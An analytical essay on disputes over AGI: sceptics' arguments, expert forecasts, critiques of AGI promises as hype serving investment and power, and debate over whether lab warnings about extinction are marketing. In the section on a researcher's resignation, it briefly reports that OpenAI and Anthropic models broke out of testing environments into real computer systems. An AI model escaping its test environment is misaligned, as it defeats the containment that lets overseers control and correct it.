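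On the day Astra was released, Marcus (2026) called it impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* and found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic models of the world. He is only partly vindicated, because although Astra's notes suggest that symbols help, as he had said when the idea was unpopular, the network may have learned to use them in training. If it did, then networks can acquire on their own what Marcus wanted engineers to build in. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the network learned this or engineers built it in because, as Marcus complained, they know little about how Astra works.

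Marcus called the robustness of this ability "THE key question". He expects Astra to do best where a machine can verify the answer, and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. This is a reasonable expectation, because a lab can let a model attempt a mathematics problem many times and reward the correct attempts, but nobody has an automatic way to grade business decisions. At the end of 2024 Marcus made a bet about ten tasks with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and in September 2026 he wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had managed any of them. If Astra or a successor managed several, that would be strong evidence against his view. He called the post "VERY tentative".

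Chollet distinguishes having a skill from being able to acquire one. Suppose two students both score 90% on a Spanish test, but one has lived in Madrid for ten years and the other started learning two weeks ago. The second learns much faster, but the scores alone don't show this. A model trained on most of the internet is like the student in Madrid, so Chollet treats its success on familiar material as weak evidence of intelligence. ARC Prize, which he co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does.

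In 2024 Chollet went much further, saying on Patel's podcast that LLMs were a dead end on the way to AGI and that OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years. In autumn 2026 Afifi-Sabet repeated the remark as Chollet's "steadfast belief" in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, and added that no LLM had come close to succeeding on ARC-AGI. The claim about ARC-AGI was out of date, since Astra had by then scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with a plain harness (the software around a model during a test) and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own memory features. Chollet's more recent statements are also more measured. In spring 2026, when the best models scored below 1%, he said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

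The improvement came within about five months and contradicted one of ARC Prize's expectations. The team had thought that even a model that solved a game would need many more actions than a person, because it would have to explore more. With the more generous harness, Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median successful player in a human baseline drawn from about 500 members of the public. The report, which Chollet and others reviewed before publication, calls Astra a "step-function change" but not AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world is much messier.

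ARC Prize expressed this reservation from the start, saying at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. But the position is becoming harder to test. No finite set of games can show that a machine could learn *any* human skill, and ARC Prize is already considering what to measure next, including open-ended innovation. A lab could also train a model on thousands of its own games of the same kind, and a high score would then partly reflect practice, as it did for the student from Madrid.

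Speaking to Milmo and Kerr in August 2025 for *‘It’s missing something’*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans compared the pursuit of AGI to an Apollo programme whose engineers don't know how gravity works or how far away the moon is. He was criticising the labs, but his objection also applies to sceptics such as LeCun. Without a theory of why these models work so well, nobody can show whether continuing the current approach will produce AGI.

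### Passing tests and doing jobs

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran the AI side of Tesla's self-driving programme, told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was still about a decade away. At Tesla he had learned how much work it takes to turn a car that drives well in a demonstration into one that a company can release. He called this work a "march of nines", because each additional nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of effort.

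Improving reliability from 99% to 99.9% and beyond matters because mistakes accumulate. Suppose an office job takes 100 steps and a single mistake spoils it. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the job correctly about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step it succeeds about 90% of the time, and at 99.99% about 99%. The first system would do very well on a test made up of single steps but would be too unreliable to do the job unsupervised. Real systems can notice and correct some of their own mistakes, so these figures are too low, but accumulated mistakes explain how a model can pass an examination and still be of limited use.

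Accuracy also differs from reliability. Suppose two systems each get 90 out of 100 invoices right. If one always fails on the ten invoices in foreign currencies, a firm can give those to a person. If the other fails on a different ten every day, somebody has to check them all. In February 2026 Narayanan, Kapoor and their co-authors proposed measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged, according to a summary by the Berkman Klein Center (2026) at Harvard.

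Astra weakens part of Karpathy's case. In 2025 he said that agents lacked, among other things, the ability to operate a computer well and to keep learning on the job. At Astra's launch, Brockman highlighted its computer use, saying that it "can zip through spreadsheets", fill out forms and move around web pages, often at superhuman speed. This is a company's account of its own product, and speed is different from the last few nines of reliability. But if Brockman is right, agents are gaining the abilities on Karpathy's list faster than his estimate of a decade would suggest.

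Other critics questioned how much the launch proved. Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 tests one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt efficiently to something new, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI. He said he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson argued that a high score shows strong performance on that benchmark but cannot by itself show that a system belongs to "a fundamentally different category of intelligence".

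Johnson is right, though the same is true of the examinations that doctors take. We trust those because a person who can pass them usually has many other abilities that the examiners didn't test. Machines have a much more uneven mix of abilities, so we can infer less about the others from one result. The inference gets stronger as the same model passes many unrelated tests, but the critics seldom say how many would be enough. If they are right, test scores will stay well ahead of the work that firms can safely hand over to AI. Their view would be hard to defend if companies began leaving whole jobs to AI systems without supervision and the error rates stayed no higher than those of the people who used to do them.

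### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, can accept most of what the labs say about future capabilities and still disagree with them about AGI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe AI as a tool whose effects spread through society gradually, and they reject the idea that it is a separate species that may become superintelligent. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They offer this view as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it.

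In May 2025, after OpenAI's o3 model had led some commentators to say that AGI had arrived, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AGI is not a milestone* in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. The essay compares AGI with the atomic bomb, which gave the Manhattan Project a clear goal because nobody could mistake the explosion and because the bomb changed the world at once. They think that no particular level of ability marks AGI's arrival, and that a company announcing it would give businesses and governments no reason to act differently the next day.

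Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument concerns the steps between an invention and its effects. In his slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of a model from the products people build with it, the early adopters and the slower adaptation of everyone else. LLMs are an invention, for example, and an AI code editor is a product. For electricity and computing, these steps took decades. They add that the modest growth of the Industrial Revolution mattered because it continued for decades.

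They also think the definition in OpenAI's charter describes the state of the world, and that no laboratory could test a model against it. Whether a machine outperforms a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients, which they should not do. The work itself also changes. As machines make some tasks cheap, people shift to tasks that machines cannot yet do, so "most economically valuable work" comes to mean a different set of tasks. A machine could automate most of the work of 2018 and still not meet the definition in 2040.

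Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability, which is how well it solves the tasks people set it, from its power, which is what people allow it to change in the world. They argue that companies have strong business reasons to keep people in charge of capable systems and that regulation can strengthen those reasons. This is the most optimistic part of their argument, because companies also have business reasons to remove a person who slows the work down, and a computer-using agent is worth more the less often it needs human approval.

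Researchers who hold this position expect economic effects to build up over decades, whatever the models can do. A large and sudden rise in productivity across many industries would count against their view. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that progress might also speed up abruptly if AI systems could improve AI research without limit, and they want early warning systems for this. They doubt it will happen, because research also depends on computing power, real-world data and researchers not all chasing the same fashionable idea. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had "autonomously post-trained" a smaller one, as Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Post-training is the later stage of training, which shapes how a model behaves. One model running one stage of training for a smaller model is far from unlimited self-improvement, but the warning systems Narayanan and Kapoor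 want should record events like this.

One objection is that the future Narayanan and Kapoor describe is hardly normal. Narayanan has said in an interview that chief executives might one day hand most or all of their big decisions to AI advisers. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a system able to do this would be AGI, or close to it. Narayanan could agree, since he denies only that reaching AGI would be a notable event. The main disagreement is about how much firms have to change before they can use such a system. Electric motors were of little use to factories until they rearranged their machines. An AI that works through the same screens as a clerk might require much less change, but Narayanan and Kapoor say they are extremely sceptical of such "drop-in replacements" for workers. If they are wrong, the history of electricity is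 a poor guide to how firms will adopt AI.

Their claim that announcements don't matter has held up better. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. A firm deciding that week whether to automate its bookkeeping would have learned much more from testing Astra on last month's invoices than from Huang's statement.

### What surveys of researchers find

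In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of the field by 24 researchers, together with a survey of 475 people. Of those who answered the question, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Journalists have cited this result many times, often loosely. Live Science reported it as the view of 76% of all 475 respondents and as a judgment about LLMs, but the question covered all current approaches, and respondents could choose which topics to answer (AAAI 2025). Only 31% answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI, and just over 55% answered those on reasoning. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students.

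The survey supports Marcus in one respect. Of the respondents who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. The panel also found that current systems struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously and lacked a structured memory of past events, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. But the respondents answered before GPT-5 and Astra came out. The question was also about scaling, so someone could doubt that bigger models would be enough and still expect a new idea to lead to AGI soon.

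Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the future of AI at Cambridge, suggested in *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) that academics and company leaders differ so much because people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work for the companies developing them. A survey whose respondents are two thirds academics therefore underrepresents optimists, just as a survey of OpenAI's staff would underrepresent doubters.

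The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts a more precise question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It also asked superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system on the market that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year this would happen if it did.

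The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert put the year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047 on the same assumption. Multiplying the experts' probabilities by 0.8 gives a rough overall forecast of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

| By the end of | Rough chance that AGI has arrived |
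|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% |
| 2050 | 40% |
| 2065 | 60% |
| 2099 | 80% |

The panel's forecast of a one-in-five chance within about thirteen years contradicts both the executives who call AGI imminent and anyone who says it will never come. That chance is also much too large to dismiss as hype. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that most of its forecasts fell far short of what lab leaders were saying about superintelligence. The experts also disagreed widely, so many of their forecasts were well above or below the median.

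The experts have since raised their expectations a little. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the share who thought AI would most probably rank as a "technology of the century" by 2040, a category that includes electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. They may still be too cautious about the near term. Their median forecast for the longest software task a model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

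This panel and the optimists disagree partly because they define AGI differently. Aaron Rosenberg, a venture capitalist who used to work at Google DeepMind, told Milmo and Kerr in August 2025 that AGI was within reach in five years if it meant performing at the 80th percentile on 80% of economically relevant digital tasks. The panel's experts had to imagine a machine that beats the 90th percentile in every desk occupation and is cheap enough for firms to buy, and their forecast was twenty years later than his.

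## Critics who say AGI serves power and investment

Other critics care more about what people gain by promising AGI than about when it will arrive. They argue that talk of AGI already attracts money, excuses costs and shapes laws, and would do so even if nobody ever built it.

Arguing that claims about AGI serve power and investment is different from saying that AI does not work. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear reactors worked, but their electricity was never that cheap, and one can ask what such promises did for the industry without doubting that the reactors ran. Many critics of AGI make both complaints, but their low opinion of the technology has held up less well than their account of the politics.

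### What the promise excuses

The linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who leads research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), published the book *The AI Con* in 2025. In *The Myth of AGI*, an essay from that June, Hanna and Bender (2025) called AGI a "vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. They argued that, in the meantime, the idea helps executives avoid accountability while collecting billions in private and public money.

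Alex Hanna and Emily Bender think the idea of AGI encourages people to treat a program that predicts words as if it could fill gaps in social services, do science by itself or fix the climate. Eric Schmidt has said that nobody should worry about the emissions of AI systems because AGI will solve climate change. Hanna and Bender also call AGI a cover for abandoning the social contract, because other public projects can look like a distraction if a superintelligence is about to make everything plentiful. Sam Altman has proposed a "universal basic compute", a share in the use of an AGI for everyone. Hanna and Bender doubt that being able to give orders to a supercomputer would meet anyone's needs.

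Their evidence about policy is mixed. They say that promises of AGI helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the House of Representatives had just passed. But four weeks after the essay appeared, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, which suggests that those promises did not strongly influence lawmakers.

In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, devoted a chapter to the mythology of AGI. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" because the goal is so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over everything else. For example, a state might have to choose between spending $100 million on a flood barrier, which engineers expect to prevent $300 million of damage, and spending it on tax relief for a data centre that might hasten AGI. If officials valued AGI at $1,000 trillion and thought the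 tax relief raised its chances by one in a million, they would value the relief at $1 billion and choose it over the barrier, though nobody can check either the value or the probability.

AI Now adds that people who sold earlier technical fixes at least had to explain how the fix would work. It also worries about who counts as an expert. Nurses have had to fight for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents for a say over facial recognition in schools. If people believe AGI will soon know everything, its builders seem to be the experts on nursing and schools too. AI Now cites a Nature paper that claimed an AI-driven laboratory had discovered more than forty new materials. Two materials chemists then pointed to systematic errors in the work.

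### How promises attract money

Scholars have studied the effects of such promises since the 1990s, in a field called the sociology of expectations. Harro van Lente, one of its founders, described how a promise can become an obligation. Researchers say what a technology will do, and funders and officials who believe them commit money and reputation to it. The researchers then have to work towards the promise to keep their support, and rivals join in for fear of being left behind. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. Chipmakers came to plan their research around his forecast, which helped make it true.

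AI Now also describes an earlier case in which ambitious AI plans attracted money and then failed. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration spent about a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly out of fear of Japan. According to AI Now, the programme did not achieve even its own goals.

The sociologist Jens Beckert explains that investors need stories because nobody can calculate the odds for something that has never existed. They act instead on an imagined future, which Beckert calls a "fictional expectation". Such an expectation can still come true. A couple who take out a mortgage on an unbuilt house also act on an imagined future, and most such houses get built.

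In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) uses "deep hype" to describe AGI promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, which are almost impossible to check now. Ordinary hype, by contrast, forms around a product and fades when the product disappoints.

His explanation starts with uncertainty. Nobody has settled what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive or how it would make money. Its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics are also unsettled. He argues that this helps its promoters, because a vague technology interests more people and is harder to discredit. Trials can show that a new kind of insulin doesn't work, but the promoters of AGI can present it as a cure for cancer one year and a matter of national defence the next, without withdrawing the earlier claim.

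Belsunces Gonçalves uses the term "sociotechnical fictions" for stories that make a machine easy to picture before it exists, including metaphors, scenarios, prototypes and technical documents. Audiences know that a film is invented, but they tend to treat a forecast in a technical report as knowledge. Stories are also easier to produce than facts, and real results make them more believable. In 2020, OpenAI researchers reported that language models improve as they grow. ChatGPT's success seemed to confirm this, which made the larger claims about AGI more credible.

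Venture capital funds, which pay for the next stage, expect most of their investments to fail and depend on a few enormous successes. If a fund thinks a company has a 5% chance of multiplying its money by 100 and a 95% chance of losing it all, each dollar returns $5 on average, so the investment is attractive even though it will probably fail. A bank lending to the same company at 8% interest would get back $1.08 per dollar at best and about five cents on average. A huge, vague promise therefore appeals far more to the fund than to the bank. Belsunces Gonçalves says that venture investors openly encourage founders to overpromise.

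Investment pays for bigger models and data centres, which people take as signs that AGI is close, and this attracts more investment. People are slow to be disappointed because the predicted dates are vague. In September 2024 Altman said that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days would end in 2030, and five thousand in 2038.

This is persuasive as an account of fundraising, but Belsunces Gonçalves claims more than it supports. He writes that AGI is a fiction because it is not technically feasible, though elsewhere he says that researchers disagree about whether it is. Beckert's idea does not require the imagined thing to be impossible. Belsunces Gonçalves also says that AGI has no clear business model, and points to OpenAI's 2025 funding round of up to $40 billion. But OpenAI already sold subscriptions and access to its models, so the investors were not betting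 on AGI alone. He also misdates the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which called for a pause in training the largest models. He places it six days after Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023, but it came out about eight weeks before the testimony.

The theory also explains too much. On this account, promoters create urgency by saying AGI is near and postpone disappointment by saying it is far off, while hope attracts investors and fear attracts attention. Belsunces Gonçalves criticises promises that nobody can check, but it is hard to think of anything a lab leader could say about AGI that he would not count as deep hype. A better test is to follow a single promise and see what it produced.

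### The Stargate announcement

On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump took office, Altman joined him at the White House with Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank and Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle to announce Stargate, a new company that would build data centres for OpenAI. In OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the partners promised to invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion "immediately", and to create hundreds of thousands of American jobs. They also named AGI as an aim, and Son told the press conference that it was coming "very, very soon". Altman called Stargate the "most important project of this era", and Trump said he would help with emergency declarations, according to Fortune (2025).

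Much of the Stargate investment would probably have happened anyway. The Christian Science Monitor's *What is Stargate, the $500 billion Trump-supported AI investment project?* notes that the first plans for Stargate date from the Biden administration, and that people already expected a huge expansion of data centres. S&P Global (2025) reported that the first $100 billion was said to include projects already under way, among them a site in Abilene, Texas.

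The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*, citing The Information, reports that by February 2026 Stargate had hired no staff and was not developing any data centres. OpenAI had tried to build its own data centres, but lenders refused to finance a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model. It then made separate deals with Oracle and SoftBank. The episode fits the different incentives of funds and banks. The promise of AGI impressed a president and some bold investors, but not lenders, who wanted to be repaid with interest.

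The Abilene site, the only large Stargate site in operation, was under construction before the Stargate announcement. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* that the site's computers can draw 824 megawatts and that it cost $31.2 billion, based on satellite images, company statements and regulatory filings. The whole city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Oracle owns the chips. SoftBank has financial responsibility for Stargate, but a spokesperson for Crusoe, one of the site's developers, told the technology critic Ed Zitron that SoftBank had no part in funding the construction, according to his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At.

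Abilene's cost is about 6% of $500 billion, and a little under half of the four years have passed. The comparison is unfair to Stargate because it leaves out money already spent on unfinished sites. In Shackelford County, also in Texas, construction is well under way, and in November 2026 the state permitted a 620-engine gas plant to power the campus, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. SoftBank has also become more involved. Its subsidiary SB Energy leased OpenAI a 10-gigawatt campus in August, according to Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. In New Mexico, however, Oracle has warned the developers that problems with power and permits may delay the site, according to a Vietnamese report, Kiến Thức's *Siêu dự án AI Stargate 500 tỷ USD mắc kẹt*.

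The promise of jobs looks weakest. *The Stargate Project* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, lists a target of more than 25,000 on-site jobs. Kern (2026) reports in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* that Oracle's representatives have said the Abilene site will provide 1,000 long-term jobs, while the Texas Tribune put the number of people needed to run it at about 100. The partners' target may include construction workers and suppliers, but they did not specify this in their announcement.

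Stargate therefore partly supports the theory. The promise helped to gather allies, and some of what it described now exists. But Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks two sites outside Stargate ahead of the project's Abilene site. Amazon built one for Anthropic, and the other belongs to Musk's xAI. Companies evidently did not need a White House announcement to build on this scale, though the leaders of Anthropic and xAI also make large promises about AI.

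Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI hype presents the future as unavoidable and undermines democratic debate. Texas is a partial counterexample. In September 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data-centre projects, and it resumed normal reviews only in mid-November. His elected successor, Gina Hinojosa, also campaigned on a pause.

### The ideologies behind AGI

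In a 2024 article, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres attribute the drive to build AGI to a group of beliefs they call TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Broadly, these movements hope to improve people through technology or to do as much good as possible, and several give great weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that the thinking behind AGI grew out of twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics and still carries its prejudices. They say the movement builds systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, and uses the language of safety to evade accountability.

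Some of the historical links to eugenics are real. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading figure in the British Eugenics Society. Bender and Hanna describe a more recent case in *Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst*, an extract from their book. An early version of Microsoft's "sparks" paper took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 newspaper statement defending *The Bell Curve*, a book that attributed differences in intelligence between racial groups mostly to genes. When Bender and Hanna pointed this out, the team removed the citation and the definition. Another link, which they don't mention, is Raymond Cattell, who advocated eugenics in the 1930s and whose name is part of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory that Hendrycks and colleagues used to define AGI.

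The origin of an idea does not settle whether it is true. Karl Pearson, who developed the correlation coefficient, was a eugenicist, and researchers still use his formula because it works. Whether GPT-5 can remember last week's conversation does not depend on Cattell's politics either. Bender and Hanna also object that "general intelligence" means a single quantity by which to rank people. That describes one tradition in psychology, but Goertzel's circle used "general" to mean that a system can handle many kinds of problem, which implies no ranking of people.

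Where a goal comes from matters because experiments cannot determine which abilities a machine ought to have. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart find that definitions of AGI rest on incompatible values. A definition based on paid work, for example, leaves out raising one's own children, and its supporters have to defend that choice.

Another problem with the TESCREAL label is that the people it covers disagree so much. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan asks whether the label is informative. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has written that slowing AI down will cause deaths, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, wants to shut its development down. Critics place both men among the ideologues of AGI, so we can't infer from the label which policy someone will support. Bender and Hanna themselves acknowledge that many investors may simply be following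 fashion.

Gebru and Torres recommend that researchers build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols. This advice does not depend on the history of eugenics. Nobody can write a complete list of tests for a machine meant to do anything. Supporters of AGI could answer that such a machine is useful because it handles unforeseen tasks, and that firms can still test each way they use it.

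### If the machines prove capable

Some of these critics' claims are about the machines themselves, and evidence can refute them. AI Now wrote in 2025 that the mythology of AGI hides the shallowness of current models, which can only reflect, compress and remix what people have made. It also said that tests such as Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath measure a narrow ability to answer closed-ended questions. That was a reasonable criticism of those tests, but it is hard to describe Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, where a model is given no question, as remixing.

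Hanna and Bender underrated the models in a similar way when they described chatbots as proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words. Learning by prediction sets no obvious limit on what a model can learn, because a system that reliably predicts the last line of a proof may have had to work out the proof. Hanna and Bender also say that claims of machine consciousness are a tactic for selling AI. One of their examples is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who decided in 2022 that a language model was sentient. Google denied it and later fired him for leaking company information, which suggests that his claim was not a sales tactic.

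If the labs are right about their technology, the political questions remain and most become more urgent. If a hospital's AI diagnoses patients better than its doctors do, people still have to decide who owns it, who answers for its mistakes and whether a nurse can overrule it. AI Now's point about the climate also holds, because even if an AI designed a cheaper battery, governments would still have to agree on emissions and rehouse people who lose their homes to floods. The critics' complaints that AGI is hype and that it concentrates power are in tension, since a useless machine would give its owners little lasting power. Anyone who fears the concentration of power therefore has more reason to worry if the technology works.

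AI Now objects to the use of AGI as a political trump card because nobody can weigh its benefits. Capable machines would weaken this argument, since officials could measure what the machines do and compare that with their costs, as they do with flood barriers.

Belsunces Gonçalves and AI Now also argue that visions of salvation or catastrophe distract from present problems such as biased algorithms, pollution and lost jobs. But concern about catastrophe need not compete with concern about these problems. A Shackelford County resident who fears the fumes from 620 gas engines and a campaigner afraid of superintelligence could both support a limit on data centres. Legislators have limited time, so one issue may sometimes take attention from the other, but Belsunces Gonçalves does not measure how often that happens.

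## The charge that warnings about AI's dangers are a sales pitch

Anthropic and OpenAI have warned for years that the technology they sell might kill everyone, and both have raised enormous sums over the same period. Many critics think the warnings helped, because a company that says its technology could end humanity is also saying that the technology is extraordinarily powerful.

### Criti-hype

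In a 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, called this kind of talk "criti-hype", meaning criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) quotes his definition. Vinsel was mostly complaining about academics and journalists. He thought they accepted companies' boasts and presented the promised benefits as dangers, without checking whether the products worked.

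Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* gives an example from social media. After 2016 many people blamed Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, for Donald Trump's election and Brexit. The journalist Joseph Bernstein pointed out that this alarm "supports Facebook's sales pitch", because if a few targeted adverts can swing a presidential election, they should also be able to sell products.

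Critics have since extended Vinsel's term "criti-hype" to insiders who warn about their own products. An academic who spreads criti-hype is only being credulous. Insiders can examine the product themselves, so their warnings are better informed, but they may also profit from those warnings.

An early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI said that people might use it to mass-produce spam and fake news, and at first released only a much smaller version. Headlines called the model too dangerous to release. OpenAI published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 looks weak now, and sceptics often bring it up when a lab holds a model back. But OpenAI had said only that misuse was possible and that a delay would give people time to study it, which is a much weaker claim than the headlines made.

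In March 2023, prominent researchers and executives signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause. Elon Musk, one of the signatories, had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, the same month. In May, more than 350 people, including Altman, signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of human extinction. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported critics' reply that AI was already doing harm through stolen data, exploited labour and heavy use of resources. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, the media scholar Michael Serazio (2026) observes that investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI since the letter. The warnings evidently did not deter investors, but this doesn't show that the warnings attracted them.

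### Coxon's resignation and the calls to slow down

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, and wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. Within two days the post had more than 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026).

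Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, but he did not call it fake. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but expected that any company under pressure to race would cut corners.

Some of his colleagues agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which is research into making AI systems do what people intend. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Samuel Marks, another team leader there, added that more senior employees were generally more worried.

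Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been giving reporters similar warnings for years, according to Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this warning spread when so many others had not. One reason may be that, the summer before, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and into real computer systems. PBS linked those disclosures to Coxon's resignation.

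Amodei and Altman then called for stronger safeguards and slower development, as Asianet Newsable reported. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Fortune (2026). President Trump called the fears a hoax.

Coxon had anticipated the suspicion and wrote in his post that it was "not a marketing stunt". He told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

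### Publicity, investors and rules against rivals

Andrew Ng saw the warnings as a publicity campaign. On 17 September he told Bloomberg TV that the "wave of PR" had returned, "for probably similar purposes" as before, and that fears of extinction were "much more science fiction than science". In a speech in New Delhi on 22 October, he said the purposes were publicity, money from investors, and regulation that would hurt competitors (NDTV Profit, 2026).

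Warnings about AI can serve as publicity because people talk about a company that says its product could end the world. Serazio adds that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could cause extinction. But he has also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and the themes he found include efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. Other adverts he mentions offer help with a book club, a child's fan letter or a eulogy. The firms do not seem to think that warnings of extinction sell subscriptions.

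Investors are a likelier audience. Ng says that a "ridiculous statement" about wiping out humanity is an effective way to convince them that a company's technology is powerful. Suppose a share in an AI company will be worth $1,000 if AI transforms the economy and $100 if it doesn't, and an investor puts the chance of transformation at 5%. The share is worth $145 to her on average. She then hears the company's scientists say that their machine might kill everyone, and raises her estimate to 10%. Even if she believes that one transformation in ten would end in extinction and leave the share worthless, its average value rises to $180. Extinction would also make her other investments worthless, so the risk of it gives her no reason to buy shares in a different company instead.

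The warning can lower the share's value if it also frightens the government. Say she sees a 30% chance that lawmakers halt the company's main business and leave the share worth $20. Its average value is then $132, less than before the warning. Whether talk of extinction raises the share price therefore depends on how politicians react, and the reaction in September included a proposed ban on superintelligence. A company that only wanted a higher share price would have been taking a considerable risk.

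Critics also point to the timing of the warnings. In May 2026 The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were warning of AI's dangers while raising capital at historic levels. By September Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public at a projected valuation of $2 trillion, according to The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the alarm could be marketing ahead of the companies' stock-market debuts. This is possible, but the timing is weak evidence because the companies raise money so often that almost anything they say comes shortly before a funding round. Direct Message News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls AI extinction talk 'complete nonsense'* (2026) makes a similar point about the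 confidential paperwork that both companies filed in June. The filings show that each took a step towards selling shares, but not that executives privately reject the concerns their staff express.

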